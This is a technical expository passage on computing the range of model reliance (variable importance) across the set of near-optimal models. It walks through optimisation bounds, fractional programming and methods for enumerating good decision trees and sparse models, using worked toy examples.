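| Weather is sunny | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every good model needs the variable for whether the driver ever drinks coffee, and switching that variable raises the loss by at least 19%. None needs the weather. Some good models use the expiry date a little, and others don't use it at all.

A wide range that starts at 1 usually means that other variables can replace this one, as X2 can replace X1 in data set B. A high upper end is weaker evidence about the variable than a high lower end. In B, the high upper end comes from a model with an oversized coefficient that another coefficient partly cancels. Few analysts would choose such a model on purpose. A generous tolerance or a very flexible model class can also widen the range.

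### Why the fitting algorithm does not matter

The definition refers to the class, the reference model, the tolerance, the loss and the data, but not to how a model is found. Suppose one analyst fits a linear model by least squares, another adds a penalty on large coefficients and a third adjusts the coefficients by hand. If each resulting model belongs to the class and has a loss within the tolerance, its reliance on the variable must lie within the range.

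An algorithm can still affect the range indirectly. In the simulation above, a training procedure produced the reference model, and cross-validation set the limit on the coefficients, which determined the model class. But once the reference model and the class are fixed, the range is valid for any way of choosing among the good models.

### What the two ends leave out

Each range describes one variable, and its ends may come from different models, so the ranges of several variables do not combine into a description of one model. In data set B, X1 and X2 play identical roles, and both have a range of 1 to 3.49. Although both lower ends are 1, a good model cannot do without both variables. A model that uses neither can only predict the mean, and its loss is 1.95, far above the limit of 1.1. The good model that relies most on X1 has a reliance of just 1.05 on X2, so no good model reaches both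 upper ends.

The same happens on a smaller scale in the coupon data. Dong and Rudin suppose that an analyst distrusts the variable for an urgent destination because the survey did not put anyone in a hurry. The good model that relies least on this variable has a reliance of 1.06, compared with 1.10 for the best logistic regression. Its loss is about 3% higher, and it relies slightly more on four other variables, for example 1.27 instead of 1.26 on never drinking coffee and 1.02 instead of 1.00 on having friends in the car. An analyst has to look at the reliance on several variables in the same model to see such trade-offs.

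The ends of the range also do not show how common the values between them are. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range gives the possible values but no estimate of the variable's importance. For example, Dong and Rudin used data on 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida to sample good logistic regressions that predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The lowest reliance was 1 for both gender and prior criminal history, but many of the sampled models had a reliance of about 1 on gender, while only a few had a reliance that low on criminal history.

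The number of good models can also grow much faster than the range. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* counts the ways to change a classifier's yes-or-no decisions on N cases without exceeding the tolerance. For a small tolerance ε, the count is roughly exp(πN·√(ε/3)). With 100 cases, the count is about 75 million for a tolerance of 0.01 and about 140 billion for 0.02. In data set A, the same doubling of the tolerance widens the range only from [1.40, 1.59] to [1.35, 1.63].

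Counting or sampling good models requires a further choice, because how common a value is depends on how the models are drawn. If all points in the circle of data set A are equally likely, fewer than 4% of the good models have a b1 in the outermost tenth of the radius on either side. An analyst who drew only models on the edge of the circle would find extreme values much more often, although the ends of the range would be the same.

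## Finding the two ends by optimisation

The ranges for data sets A and B came from formulas with only two coefficients. A real model may have dozens, and its class usually contains infinitely many models, so an analyst cannot check them one by one. For some classes, an analyst can list the good models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts such listing with methods that look only for the extremes of the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues take the second approach.

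The method uses the ordinary and switched losses computed on a sample. It assumes every model in the class has an ordinary loss above zero, because the reliance would otherwise be undefined. The loss limit is the highest loss a good model may have, which is the reference model's loss plus the tolerance. In the running example it is 1.1.

### Why a ratio is hard to minimise

Training a linear model with squared error is a convex problem. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the coefficients, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest point. The switched loss is also convex, but reliance is the ratio of the two losses, and a ratio of two convex functions is generally not convex.

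Data set A shows this with a single coefficient. Suppose b2 stays at 0.5 and only b1 varies. The reliance on X1 is then

MR = 1 + b1 ÷ (1 + (b1 − 0.5)²)

This function has a trough of 0.69 at b1 = −1.12 and a peak of 1.81 at b1 = 1.12, and it approaches 1 as b1 becomes large in either direction. A downhill search that starts at b1 = 2 moves towards larger coefficients and never finds the trough. In this example, the loss limit of 1.1 excludes both turning points because it keeps b1 between 0.18 and 0.82. With 30 coefficients, nobody can plot the function, and it is hard to rule out several peaks and troughs among the good models.

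The usual solution comes from fractional programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with ratios. According to *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025), a 1967 paper by Dinkelbach laid the theoretical basis for optimising ratios of nonlinear functions. Dinkelbach's method starts with a guess λ for the lowest ratio and minimises the numerator minus λ times the denominator. If the minimum is negative, the candidate that attains it has a ratio below λ, and that ratio becomes the next guess. If the minimum is zero, λ is the lowest ratio. *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) states that the guesses converge superlinearly, which means the error shrinks by an ever larger factor from one step to the next.

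Fisher and colleagues had to change this method because a good model must also keep the denominator, its ordinary loss, below the limit. Without the limit, the search for the highest reliance in data set B would end at a model with a reliance of about 10.5 and a loss of about 19, compared with 1 for the best model.

### Each model as a point

The adapted method is easiest to follow on a plot where each model is a point, with its ordinary loss on the horizontal axis and its switched loss on the vertical axis. A model's reliance is its switched loss divided by its ordinary loss, which is the slope of the line from the origin to its point. In data set A, the best model is at (1, 1.5), so its reliance is 1.5. The good models are the points to the left of a vertical line at the loss limit. The lower end of the range is the smallest slope among these models, and the upper end is the largest.

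To find the flattest slope, Fisher and colleagues choose a number γ and minimise the weighted sum

γ × ordinary loss + switched loss

over the whole class, without imposing the loss limit. Call the minimum h. Every model's weighted sum is then at least h, so no point on the plot lies below the line

switched loss = h − γ × ordinary loss

Take γ = 1 in data set A. The weighted sum is lowest for the model 0.25·X1 + 0.5·X2, which has an ordinary loss of 1.0625 and a switched loss of 1.3125, so h is 2.375. Every linear model therefore satisfies

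ordinary loss + switched loss ≥ 2.375

Dividing by the ordinary loss gives 1 + MR ≥ 2.375 ÷ ordinary loss. A good model's ordinary loss is at most 1.1, so 1 + MR is at least 2.159 and the reliance is at least 1.159. On the plot, this bound is the slope of the line from the origin to the point where the minimisation line meets the loss limit.

The general result is Lemma 9 in the paper. If h is zero or more, every good model satisfies

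MR ≥ h ÷ loss limit − γ

The condition on h is needed because the argument replaces each model's ordinary loss with the limit, which would reverse the inequality if h were negative.

One minimisation thus gives a lower bound on the reliance of infinitely many models. Because h does not depend on the loss limit, the analyst can compute the bound for any limit without another minimisation. For example, if h = 2.375 and γ = 1, every model with a loss up to 1.05 has a reliance of at least 1.26. Each choice of γ gives a curve of the bound against the loss limit, and all the curves are valid simultaneously.

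### Choosing the weight for the lower end

Some values of γ give better bounds than others. Raising γ puts more emphasis on the ordinary loss. Fisher and colleagues prove in Lemma 10 that, as γ rises, h never falls and the ordinary loss of the minimiser (the model with the lowest weighted sum) never rises. They also prove that lowering γ improves the bound as long as the minimiser's loss stays within the limit, and worsens it after that.

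The best γ is therefore the smallest one for which the minimiser is a good model and h is at least zero. A binary search can find it by trying a lower value when both conditions hold and a higher value otherwise. Each step halves the interval that can contain the best value, so ten steps narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

Three trials are enough to bring data set A close to the answer:

| γ | Minimiser | Its ordinary loss | Lower bound at limit 1.1 |
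|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5·X2 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.25·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.17·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

At γ = 0, the ordinary loss has no influence, and the minimiser ignores X1. Its loss is too high, so γ must rise. At γ = 1, the minimiser is well within the limit, so γ can fall. At γ = 0.5, its loss is only slightly too high, and the bound matches the lower end found earlier, 1.17, to two decimals. The bounds from γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 are valid even though their minimisers exceeded the limit, because the lemma requires only that h is not negative.

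In data set B the first trial, γ = 0, is enough. The minimiser is 0.95·X2, the good model found earlier that ignores X1. The bound is 1.0475 ÷ 1.1 = 0.95, so the lower end lies between 0.95 and 1. Searching negative values of γ would give the exact figure, 0.97, at about γ = −0.41, but this would add little.

### The upper end of data set B

For the steepest slope, Fisher and colleagues put γ on the switched loss and minimise

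ordinary loss + γ × switched loss

with γ below zero. The minus sign rewards a high switched loss, so the minimiser predicts well on unaltered data and badly after the switch. Write h again for the minimum. If h is at least zero, Lemma 13 states that every good model satisfies

MR ≤ (1 − h ÷ loss limit) ÷ |γ|

where |γ| is γ without its minus sign. The derivation is the same as before. With γ = −0.03 in data set B, the minimum is 0.949, so every linear model satisfies

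ordinary loss − 0.03 × switched loss ≥ 0.949

Dividing by the ordinary loss gives 1 − 0.03 × MR ≥ 0.949 ÷ ordinary loss. A good model's ordinary loss is at most 1.1, so the right-hand side is at least 0.949 ÷ 1.1 = 0.863. The reliance is therefore at most 0.137 ÷ 0.03, or about 4.57.

This is far above the best known reliance, so the search continues. Lemma 14 is the counterpart of Lemma 10. As γ falls further below zero, h falls, and the minimiser's ordinary loss rises or stays the same. The upper bound tightens until the minimiser's loss reaches the limit, then loosens. The search can always start at γ = 0, where the minimiser is the model with the lowest ordinary loss, which is within any limit that the class can meet.

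| γ | Coefficients of the minimiser | Its ordinary loss | Its reliance | Upper bound at limit 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 1.008 | 1.95 | 4.57 |
| −0.08 | 2.40 and −1.40 | 1.722 | 7.16 | 4.14 |
| −0.06 | 1.21 and −0.21 | 1.102 | 3.51 | 3.49 |

At γ = −0.03, the minimiser is well within the limit, so γ can go lower. At γ = −0.08, the minimiser's loss is 1.722, far above the limit, and its coefficients are large and opposite in sign. The bound of 4.14 is still valid, and better than the first one. At γ = −0.06, the minimiser misses the limit by less than 0.002, and the bound falls to 3.49.

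To show that an upper bound is close to the true maximum, the analyst needs a good model whose reliance comes near it. At γ = −0.0598 the minimiser has a loss of 1.0999, just inside the limit, and a reliance of 3.492. The bound at γ = −0.06 is 3.494 before rounding, so the upper end must lie between 3.492 and 3.494. By the lemmas, a bound is exact if the minimiser's loss equals the limit or if h is zero.

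The reliance of any good model must lie within the range, so it gives an inner bound on each end, however the analyst found the model. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum, as a supplement. The lemmas give outer bounds, and if the inner and outer bounds on an end meet, that end is known exactly. A random search alone could miss the most extreme model without the analyst knowing.

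The three minimisations in the table also bound the upper end at the other tolerances used earlier:

| Loss limit | Bound from γ = −0.03 | Bound from γ = −0.06 | Bound from γ = −0.08 | Actual upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2.01 | 2.32 | 3.40 | 2.00 |
| 1.05 | 3.20 | 2.87 | 3.74 | 2.81 |
| 1.10 | 4.57 | 3.49 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| 1.25 | 8.02 | 5.07 | 5.14 | 4.90 |

The smallest entry in each row is the best of the three bounds. The weight of −0.03 gives a poor bound for a limit of 1.1 but a nearly exact one for a limit of 1.01, because its minimiser has a loss of 1.008. Fisher and colleagues draw the combined bounds as a bowl-shaped outline on a plot of reliance against loss. Every model in the class lies inside the outline, and the search tightens it near the tolerance of interest.

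Lemma 13 also implies that if h is at least zero, no model in the class has a reliance above 1 ÷ |γ|, whatever its loss. In data set B, h reaches zero at γ = −0.0952, which gives the bound of 10.5 for the whole class. When γ is below −0.1, the weighted sum has no minimum, because it falls without limit as one coefficient grows and the other shrinks, so the lemma gives no bound.

### What a solver has to deliver

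The lemmas turn a hard problem about ratios into a series of minimisations, but the results are only as reliable as those minimisations. If a solver stops at a local minimum and reports too high a value of h, the upper bound will be too low, and the analyst would wrongly claim that no good model relies on the variable more than that. *Globally Optimal Solutions to a Class of Fractional Optimization Problems* (2023) states the same condition for Dinkelbach's method, which guarantees a global optimum only if the solver finds the global optimum of each subproblem.

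If the solver finds only a lower bound on h, that value can replace h in either lemma. The resulting bound is looser but still correct, so the method can be used even when a problem is too hard to solve exactly.

### What convexity delivers for the lower end

Many model classes besides linear regression have a convex loss. In logistic regression, for example, the usual loss for each observation is convex in the coefficients. The switched loss is then also convex, because it is an average of the same loss over altered observations. When γ is zero or more, the weighted sum for the lower end is convex too, because its weights are nonnegative.

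This sum has a simple interpretation. The earlier table for three flats paired each flat with each floor area. If every such pairing counts as a row of data, n observations give n² rows. The weighted sum for the lower end is the total loss over these rows, with weights of

- γ ÷ n for a row in which an observation keeps its own value
- 1 ÷ (n(n − 1)) for a row in which it has another observation's value

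Minimising the sum is therefore ordinary training on a larger, reweighted sample. This larger sample can be hard to handle, since 1,000 observations produce a million rows. The estimator that swaps values between two halves of the original sample reduces this to about 2,000 rows.

If γ were negative, the diagonal rows would have negative weights and the sum might no longer be convex. Fisher and colleagues' Proposition 11 gives conditions under which the search never needs a negative γ. The first is that the loss depends on the input variables only through the model's prediction, as it does for squared error and most other common losses. The second is that irrelevant information does not improve predictions, meaning that whenever X1 is independent of the outcome and of the other variables, at least one of the best models in the class ignores X1.

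The proof starts with γ = 1 ÷ (n − 1), which is 0.5 for the three flats and gives all n² rows the same weight. Every floor area appears equally often with every flat, so floor area is unrelated to everything else in this enlarged sample. By the second condition, some minimiser ignores it and has a reliance of 1. At γ = 0, the minimiser has the lowest switched loss in the class, so its switched loss is no higher than the first minimiser's. By Lemma 10, its ordinary loss is no lower, so its reliance is at most 1.

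If the minimiser at γ = 0 is a good model, the analyst has found one with a reliance of 1 or less and can stop searching, as in data set B. If the minimiser's loss is above the limit, the analyst has to raise γ, as in data set A, so every later trial has a positive weight.

The second condition can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. A class that forces floor area and number of rooms to have the same coefficient contains no useful model that ignores only one of them. The condition can also fail for linear models without a constant term, because X1 can replace the missing constant if its mean isn't zero, even when X1 carries no information. The proposition also holds only approximately for the half-sample estimator, which pairs each observation with just one other and so doesn't make X1 fully independent of the rest. In that case, restricting the search to nonnegative weights still gives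 a valid bound, but the bound may be looser.

Suppose the conditions hold, the loss is convex, and the minimiser at γ = 0 exceeds the loss limit. The good model with the lowest switched loss then lies exactly at the limit, because from any point inside the limit a small move towards the γ = 0 model would lower the switched loss further. This model has the smallest numerator and the largest denominator of any good model, so no good model has a lower reliance. In data set A, its switched loss is 1.284, and dividing this by the loss limit of 1.1 gives a reliance of 1.17. Computing the lower end therefore means minimising the switched loss subject to the loss limit, which is a convex problem.

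### Why convexity is not enough for the upper end

The search for the upper end is harder. It uses a negative γ at every step after the first, so the weighted sum is the ordinary loss minus a multiple of the switched loss. Both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, but their difference can have almost any shape. Minimising such a function is called a difference-of-convex program.

Dinkelbach's method has the same limitation. For its subproblems to be convex, the numerator should be convex and the denominator concave (shaped like an upside-down bowl), with suitable signs. *Quasi-difference-convexity* (2025) calls such requirements "rather restrictive". Model reliance does not meet them because its numerator and denominator are both convex.

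The difficulty is easy to see when γ is so far below zero that only the switched loss matters. The task is then to find the highest point of a bowl over some region. A bowl has one lowest point, but if the region has many corners, each corner can be higher than everything near it. An uphill search stops at one of these corners, which may not be the highest.

For such problems, Fisher and colleagues propose branch and bound, a method that divides the space of coefficients into pieces and computes a lower limit for the weighted sum on each piece. With two coefficients the pieces are triangles, and with more they are the corresponding shapes with flat sides (simplexes). The procedure has four steps:

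1. On each piece, replace the subtracted bowl by the flat surface that agrees with it at the corners.
2. Minimise the first bowl minus this flat surface. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find the exact minimum.
3. Discard the pieces whose minimum is too high for them to contain the answer.
4. Divide the piece with the lowest minimum into smaller ones and repeat.

The replacement is safe because a bowl never rises above the flat surface that connects its values at the corners. Subtracting the surface instead of the bowl therefore subtracts at least as much, so the computed minimum is at or below the true one. A value of h that is too low still gives a correct bound, as the previous section on solvers showed.

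The procedure can be slow because the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of coefficients. For the function b² between 0 and 1, the straight line connecting the two ends exceeds the function by up to 0.25 in the middle. On each half of the interval the largest gap is 0.0625, so halving the width divides the gap by four. Halving every direction produces two pieces with one coefficient, 1,024 with ten, and over a million with 20. Discarding pieces early saves much of this work, but Fisher and colleagues warn that the procedure may converge slowly when there are many coefficients and leave very conservative bounds. An analyst who stops early has a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the reliance of any good model.

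If the loss is convex, the analyst can therefore compute the lower end by convex optimisation, provided that the conditions of Proposition 11 hold and "1 or less" is an acceptable answer. For the upper end, convexity guarantees only that solving a series of convex problems will produce valid bounds, which may not become tight within a reasonable time.

### Why squared error is easier

Linear models with squared error escape this problem. Both of their losses are quadratic functions of the coefficients, with no powers higher than two. Any weighted sum of the losses is therefore quadratic too, whatever the signs of the weights. Fisher and colleagues write it, apart from a constant and a scale factor, as

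β′Qβ − 2q′β

where β is the list of coefficients, and the matrix Q and the vector q depend on the data and the weights. The first term collects the squares and products of the coefficients, and the second collects the terms in which a coefficient appears alone.

If Q makes the function bowl-shaped, setting the slopes to zero gives a system of linear equations whose solution is the exact minimiser. If Q makes the function curve downwards in some direction, there is no minimum and the trial γ is too low. In data set B this happens when γ is below −0.1. The entries of Q and q are sums over the data, and the shortcut described earlier computes them in time proportional to the number of observations. The analyst computes them once and reuses them for each trial value of γ.

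The method also covers ridge-type models. Fisher and colleagues restrict the class to linear models for which a weighted sum of squares and products of the coefficients is at most some number r. The minimisation then has a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint. If the constraint limits every coefficient, a solution always exists, even when the objective curves downwards. But such an objective may have several local minima, so it isn't obvious that a solver can find the lowest one.

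A penalty makes this possible. Suppose that the search tries γ = −0.15 in data set B and that the class requires b1² + b2² ≤ 4. The weighted sum curves downwards, with a coefficient of −0.05 on the squared distance, in the direction where b1 rises as b2 falls. Choose a number μ of zero or more and add

μ × (b1² + b2² − 4)

to the weighted sum. For coefficients that satisfy the constraint, this term is zero or negative. Adding it can only lower the function there, so the minimum of the new function over all coefficients is no higher than the constrained minimum. And once μ exceeds 0.05, the new function is a bowl, whose minimum is easy to compute. Each such μ gives a lower limit for h, and the analyst looks for the μ that gives the highest one.

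With the best penalty, this limit equals the true minimum for a quadratic objective with a single quadratic constraint, although a gap remains for most nonconvex problems. The only condition is that some choice of coefficients strictly satisfies the constraint. This equality is called strong duality, and Wang and Xia (2014), in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, trace it to a classical result called the S-lemma. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* (2019) uses the term "hidden convexity" for nonconvex problems that have strong duality. Engineers have studied one special case for decades, because many general-purpose optimisers repeatedly minimise a quadratic approximation within a small ball around the current point.

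The same result shows that for linear models without a cap, the γ search can reach the exact ends of the range. Some good model has a reliance above a given value t if the switched loss minus t times the ordinary loss can be positive while the ordinary loss stays within the limit. Both this difference and the ordinary loss are quadratic, and the loss limit is the only constraint. Strong duality therefore guarantees that some penalty on the loss limit can be used to prove whether such a model exists. This penalty corresponds to a value of γ in Lemma 13, which is why the search in data set B converged to 3.49 instead of stopping above it.

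With a cap on the coefficients, the original problem has two quadratic constraints, the cap and the loss limit. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* establishes strong duality for two such constraints only under additional assumptions. Each step of the search is still exact and every bound valid, but the best bound could remain somewhat above the reliance of any good model. Fisher and colleagues plot the models that the search finds, which shows where the bounds are exact.

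*Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Bound-Constrained Quadratic Fractional Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to other problems with quadratic ratios. It combines an outer Dinkelbach search with a solver that finds the global minimum of each quadratic subproblem, even when some variables must be whole numbers.

For uncorrelated variables, an explicit formula can replace the search if the models are linear and predict almost perfectly. *Addressing the Rashomon Effect through ranking aggregation* (Sessa, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers this case. The difference between switched and ordinary loss is then approximately twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance, the formula given earlier for the true model, so the largest and smallest coefficients among the good models give the range directly. Sessa and colleagues point out that the approximation depends on a negligible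 error. In data set A, where noise accounts for two thirds of the outcome's variance, the formula gives a range of 0.07 to 1.33 for the difference, while the actual range is 0.18 to 0.82.

### Kernel models

The quadratic method extends to some models that are far from linear in the input variables. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two observations are, for example by a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The analyst chooses R reference points, often the training observations themselves, and the model predicts

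baseline + α1 × similarity to the first point + … + αR × similarity to the last point

The baseline is an estimate of the average outcome, and the models differ in their weights, α1 to αR. An estate agent could predict a flat's price in this way from its similarity to 500 flats already sold. The prediction can be a nonlinear function of the variables, and the effect of one variable can depend on others. For instance, a large floor area might raise the price more near the centre than in the suburbs.

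The prediction is linear in the weights, so with squared error both losses are quadratic in the weights. To prevent overfitting, Fisher and colleagues cap a quadratic function of the weights that roughly measures how sharply the predictions can vary. The problem again has a quadratic objective with one quadratic constraint, and a solver can minimise it globally for any γ.

This class takes more computation than linear models. Switching floor areas changes a flat's similarity to every reference point, and the shortcut that avoids going through all the pairs no longer applies. With 1,000 observations and 500 reference points, the switched sample has 999,000 rows, and each needs 500 similarities. The quadratic problem has 500 unknowns, although the original data may have only a few variables. Fisher and colleagues used this class in their main application, which studied a risk score from the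 criminal courts.

### Which classes are manageable

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici summarise how hard the two ends are to compute for different model classes. A problem is "tractable" if a computer can solve it reliably in a reasonable time.

| Model class and loss | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models with squared error, with or without a ridge-type cap | Highly tractable (quadratic objective, at most one quadratic constraint) | Highly tractable (same method) |
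| Kernel models with squared error | Moderately tractable (quadratic objective, one quadratic constraint) | Moderately tractable (same method) |
| Classes in which irrelevant variables do not improve predictions | Moderately tractable (convex problems) | Potentially intractable |
| Classes in which minimising the ordinary loss is a convex problem | Potentially intractable (difference-of-convex programs) | Potentially intractable (difference-of-convex programs) |

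A class can benefit from more than one of the rows. Logistic regression with a constant term and no cap on its coefficients belongs to the last two. Its lower end is moderately tractable because irrelevant variables do not help the model predict, and branch and bound can at least bound its upper end. The polynomial classifiers in the earlier simulation have ten coefficients and use hinge loss, which is also convex. Fisher and colleagues describe the two extreme models they found there as approximate.

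The entry "convex problems" in the third row assumes a convex loss, but Proposition 11 does not require one. Without a convex loss, the proposition still shows that each step towards the lower end is no harder than training a model of the same class on a reweighted sample of n² rows. This is useful if such models can be trained reliably. No method is guaranteed to find the lowest training loss for neural networks, and Fisher and colleagues left computing either end for such classes as an open problem.

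## Computing the range for trees, forests, sparse models and neural networks

The methods of Fisher and colleagues reliably find both ends of the range only for linear and kernel models with squared error. This left out much of what analysts use in practice, including decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

Later methods produce ranges for some of these model classes. They differ in speed and in what an analyst can conclude from the ranges.

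### What a computed range can guarantee

If a program can list every good model, the analyst measures how much each one relies on the variable, and the smallest and largest values are the exact ends of the range.

If the list would be too long, the analyst can relax the problem by allowing more models so that it becomes easy to solve. For example, a rule that adds up whole-number points is easier to optimise if the points may be fractions. The enlarged set still contains every good model, so its range can be too wide but never too narrow.

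The analyst can also search for good models or sample them. This gives inner bounds, like those from simulated annealing, so the range can be too narrow but never too wide.

The table shows all three kinds of range for X1 in data set A, with a tolerance of 0.1.

| How the range was obtained | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Three good models | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| All good models | 1.17 | 1.74 |
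| Relaxed problem | 1.14 | 1.82 |

The three models in the first row are the best model, 0.3·X1 + 0.5·X2, and 0.7·X1 + 0.5·X2. In the last row, 1.14 is the bound from the γ search at γ = 0. The value 1.82 comes from combining the largest coefficient of any good model, 0.816, with the lowest possible loss, 1, although no single model has both.

The last row proves that every good model relies on X1, because its range starts above 1 even though it is too wide. The first row cannot prove this, since a fourth model might have had a reliance of 1. Unlike the relaxed range, though, it does prove that some good model has a reliance of 1.67.

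### Listing every good decision tree

There are finitely many trees of limited depth that use only yes-or-no splits on a fixed list of columns, but the number is enormous. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for 20 columns and a depth of four, meaning at most four splits before a prediction.

TreeFARMS, the algorithm introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, lists all the good trees without checking every candidate. It scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf (an endpoint where the tree makes a prediction). A tree is good if its score is within a chosen percentage of the best score.

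The saving is possible because a tree's score is the sum of the scores of its two subtrees. The first question divides the data into two groups, and each subtree handles one. Suppose there are 1,000 loans, each leaf adds as much to the score as 10 errors, and the best tree scores 200. With a tolerance of 3%, the limit is 206.

- One first question leads to groups whose best subtrees score 90 and 112. The total is 202, so some good trees start with this question. The left subtree may score up to 94 (206 − 112) and the right one up to 116 (206 − 90), and the program repeats the procedure inside each group with these new limits.
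- Another first question leads to best subtrees of 95 and 115. The total is 210, so the program discards every tree that starts with this question.

When different series of questions lead to the same group of loans, the program reuses its earlier result for that group. It also stores subtrees instead of whole trees. If any of 1,000 left subtrees can be paired with any of 1,000 right ones, 2,000 stored subtrees represent a million trees.

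With the complete list, an analyst can compute the exact range of model reliance, but only for the penalised score and the chosen depth. A tree with few errors but many leaves may fall outside the limit on that score, and the range then excludes its reliance. The analyst also has to convert columns with many possible values into yes-or-no columns first, such as "more than three prior convictions". One original variable may produce several of these columns, and its reliance is the effect of switching all of them together.

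### Good trees in order

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance in advance and returns the trees in no particular order. If the tolerance is too large, the program may run out of time or memory, and the trees it has found by then may not be the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* solves this with SORTD, an algorithm that finds the trees in order, starting with the best.

SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each group of observations and extends it only when necessary. Suppose the left subtrees in the loan example score 90 and 93, and the right ones 112 and 113. The best pair scores 202 (90 + 112). Moving one step down either list gives the next candidates, 205 (93 + 112) and 203 (90 + 113). SORTD returns 203 and keeps 205 for later.

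Because of the order, an analyst who stops after 10,000 trees has every good tree for some smaller tolerance, so the range of model reliance is exact for that tolerance.

In tests on 30 data sets, with depths of three to five and up to a million trees, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. Most runs took under ten seconds, even at depth five. Part of the gain comes from how SORTD handles the last two levels of a tree, where it computes all the error counts from a table of how often each pair of columns occurs together.

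The same paper tests whether a short list of trees is enough to judge which variables matter. It measures a variable's importance by removing the variable, rebuilding the set of good trees and recording how much worse the scores become, which is different from model reliance. The test used 29 data sets, each resampled 20 times because importance can change from sample to sample, and used the 10,000 best trees as the standard for comparison.

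| Agreement with the 10,000 best trees | Best tree alone | 100 best trees |
|---|---|---|
| Five most important variables nearly the same (overlap of at least 0.8) | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
| Similar ranking of all variables (rank correlation of at least 0.7) | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

A hundred trees usually identify the leading variables, but in 12 of the 29 data sets they do not reproduce the full ranking well. The result also gives little information about the ends of a range, because the tree that relies most on a variable may rank 9,000th. The 100 best trees also generally correspond to a much smaller tolerance than the 10,000 best.

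### Sparse linear models

A linear model is sparse if it uses only a few of the available variables. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) list every set of at most k variables that supports a good model. Their method covers generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression.

The program uses branch and bound, this time on the choice of variables. At each step it has included some variables, excluded others and left the rest undecided. It then solves a relaxed problem in which an undecided variable may be partly included, say 30%, as long as the total stays within k. The relaxed problem is convex, and its lowest loss is no higher than that of any model the program could reach from this point. If this loss is above the limit for good models, the program discards all of those models. Otherwise, it picks an undecided variable and tries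 both including and excluding it.

Relaxation therefore helps produce an exact list here, because the program uses it only to rule out sets that cannot qualify. Listing all the good sets takes more work than finding the single best model, because the program has to keep anything within the tolerance instead of discarding whatever cannot beat the best loss so far.

Liu and Lodi speed up the search by processing thousands of partial choices at a time on a graphics processor. On one logistic regression problem with 500 highly correlated variables, their program examined 3.76 million partial choices in 72 minutes and proved which model was best. An earlier program that handled them one at a time examined about 45,000 before reaching its three-hour limit. These times are for finding only the best model, not the whole list.

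For each set of variables, the program stores only the coefficients with the lowest penalised loss. This is enough to compare sets of variables, but it can miss much of the range of reliance. In data set A, with a tolerance of 0.1 and squared error without a penalty, the only qualifying set contains both X1 and X2. Its best model has a reliance of 1.5 on X1, so the "range" would be a single number, while the actual range is 1.17 to 1.74. In data set B three sets qualify:

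| Variables used | Best model | Its loss | Its reliance on X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| X2 only | 0.95·X2 | 1.0475 | 1.00 |
| X1 only | 0.95·X1 | 1.0475 | 2.72 |

The list correctly shows that a good model can omit X1, but it gives the upper end of the range as 2.72 instead of 3.49. With squared error, an analyst could find the full range by running the γ search separately within each listed set and taking the lowest and highest results, because every good sparse model uses one of these sets.

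Liu and Lodi also measure reliance differently. They delete a variable's term from the fitted model, keep the other coefficients and record the rise in loss. In a test with 1,000 variables, of which ten affected the outcome, they collected the 1,000 best sets of variables within a tolerance of 10%. The variables that appeared most often were the ten true ones, except that variable 599 appeared in place of variable 600. The two received similar importance scores, so they seem nearly interchangeable.

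### Additive models and scoring systems

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* studies generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. It keeps the set of variables fixed and lets the coefficients that shape the curves vary, which is the opposite of Liu and Lodi's approach.

There are infinitely many such models, so a program cannot list them, but it can approximate the set of good ones with a convex region centred on the best coefficients, like the ellipses in the running example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how the additive-model paper then bounds a variable's importance by solving convex problems in place of the original ones. The resulting range may be too narrow if the region leaves out good models, or too wide if it includes bad ones.

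The survey also describes a 2025 method by Langlade and colleagues for scoring systems (rules that add up points) and decision diagrams (like trees, but with branches that can rejoin). The method uses the actual number of errors instead of a smoother substitute, and it sets a fixed limit on the size of the model. A solver for problems with whole-number variables then computes the lowest and highest values of a property among the good models and certifies that none lies outside that range. Langlade and colleagues mainly study fairness. The switched loss of a scoring system is also a count of errors, so the same approach could in principle give certified ranges of reliance, although the number of rows would grow from n to almost n² unless the analyst used the half-sample estimator.

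### Faster tree lists with gaps

Listing every tree that predicts well becomes slow when the data have hundreds of columns. PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, saves time but may miss some of these trees.

An exact program must find the best possible subtree for each group before it can discard a question. PRAXIS builds a reasonably good subtree with a fast method, which chooses each question by how well a simple step-by-step procedure would complete the tree. In the loan example, one first question had best subtrees of 90 and 112, for a total of 202. If the fast method finds only subtrees of 91 and 116, the total is 207, which is above the limit of 206, so PRAXIS discards the question and loses all the good trees that start with it.

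PRAXIS makes such losses rarer by revising its limits during the search. If it finds a better subtree for one group than the fast method did, it raises the other group's score limit correspondingly and searches that group again.

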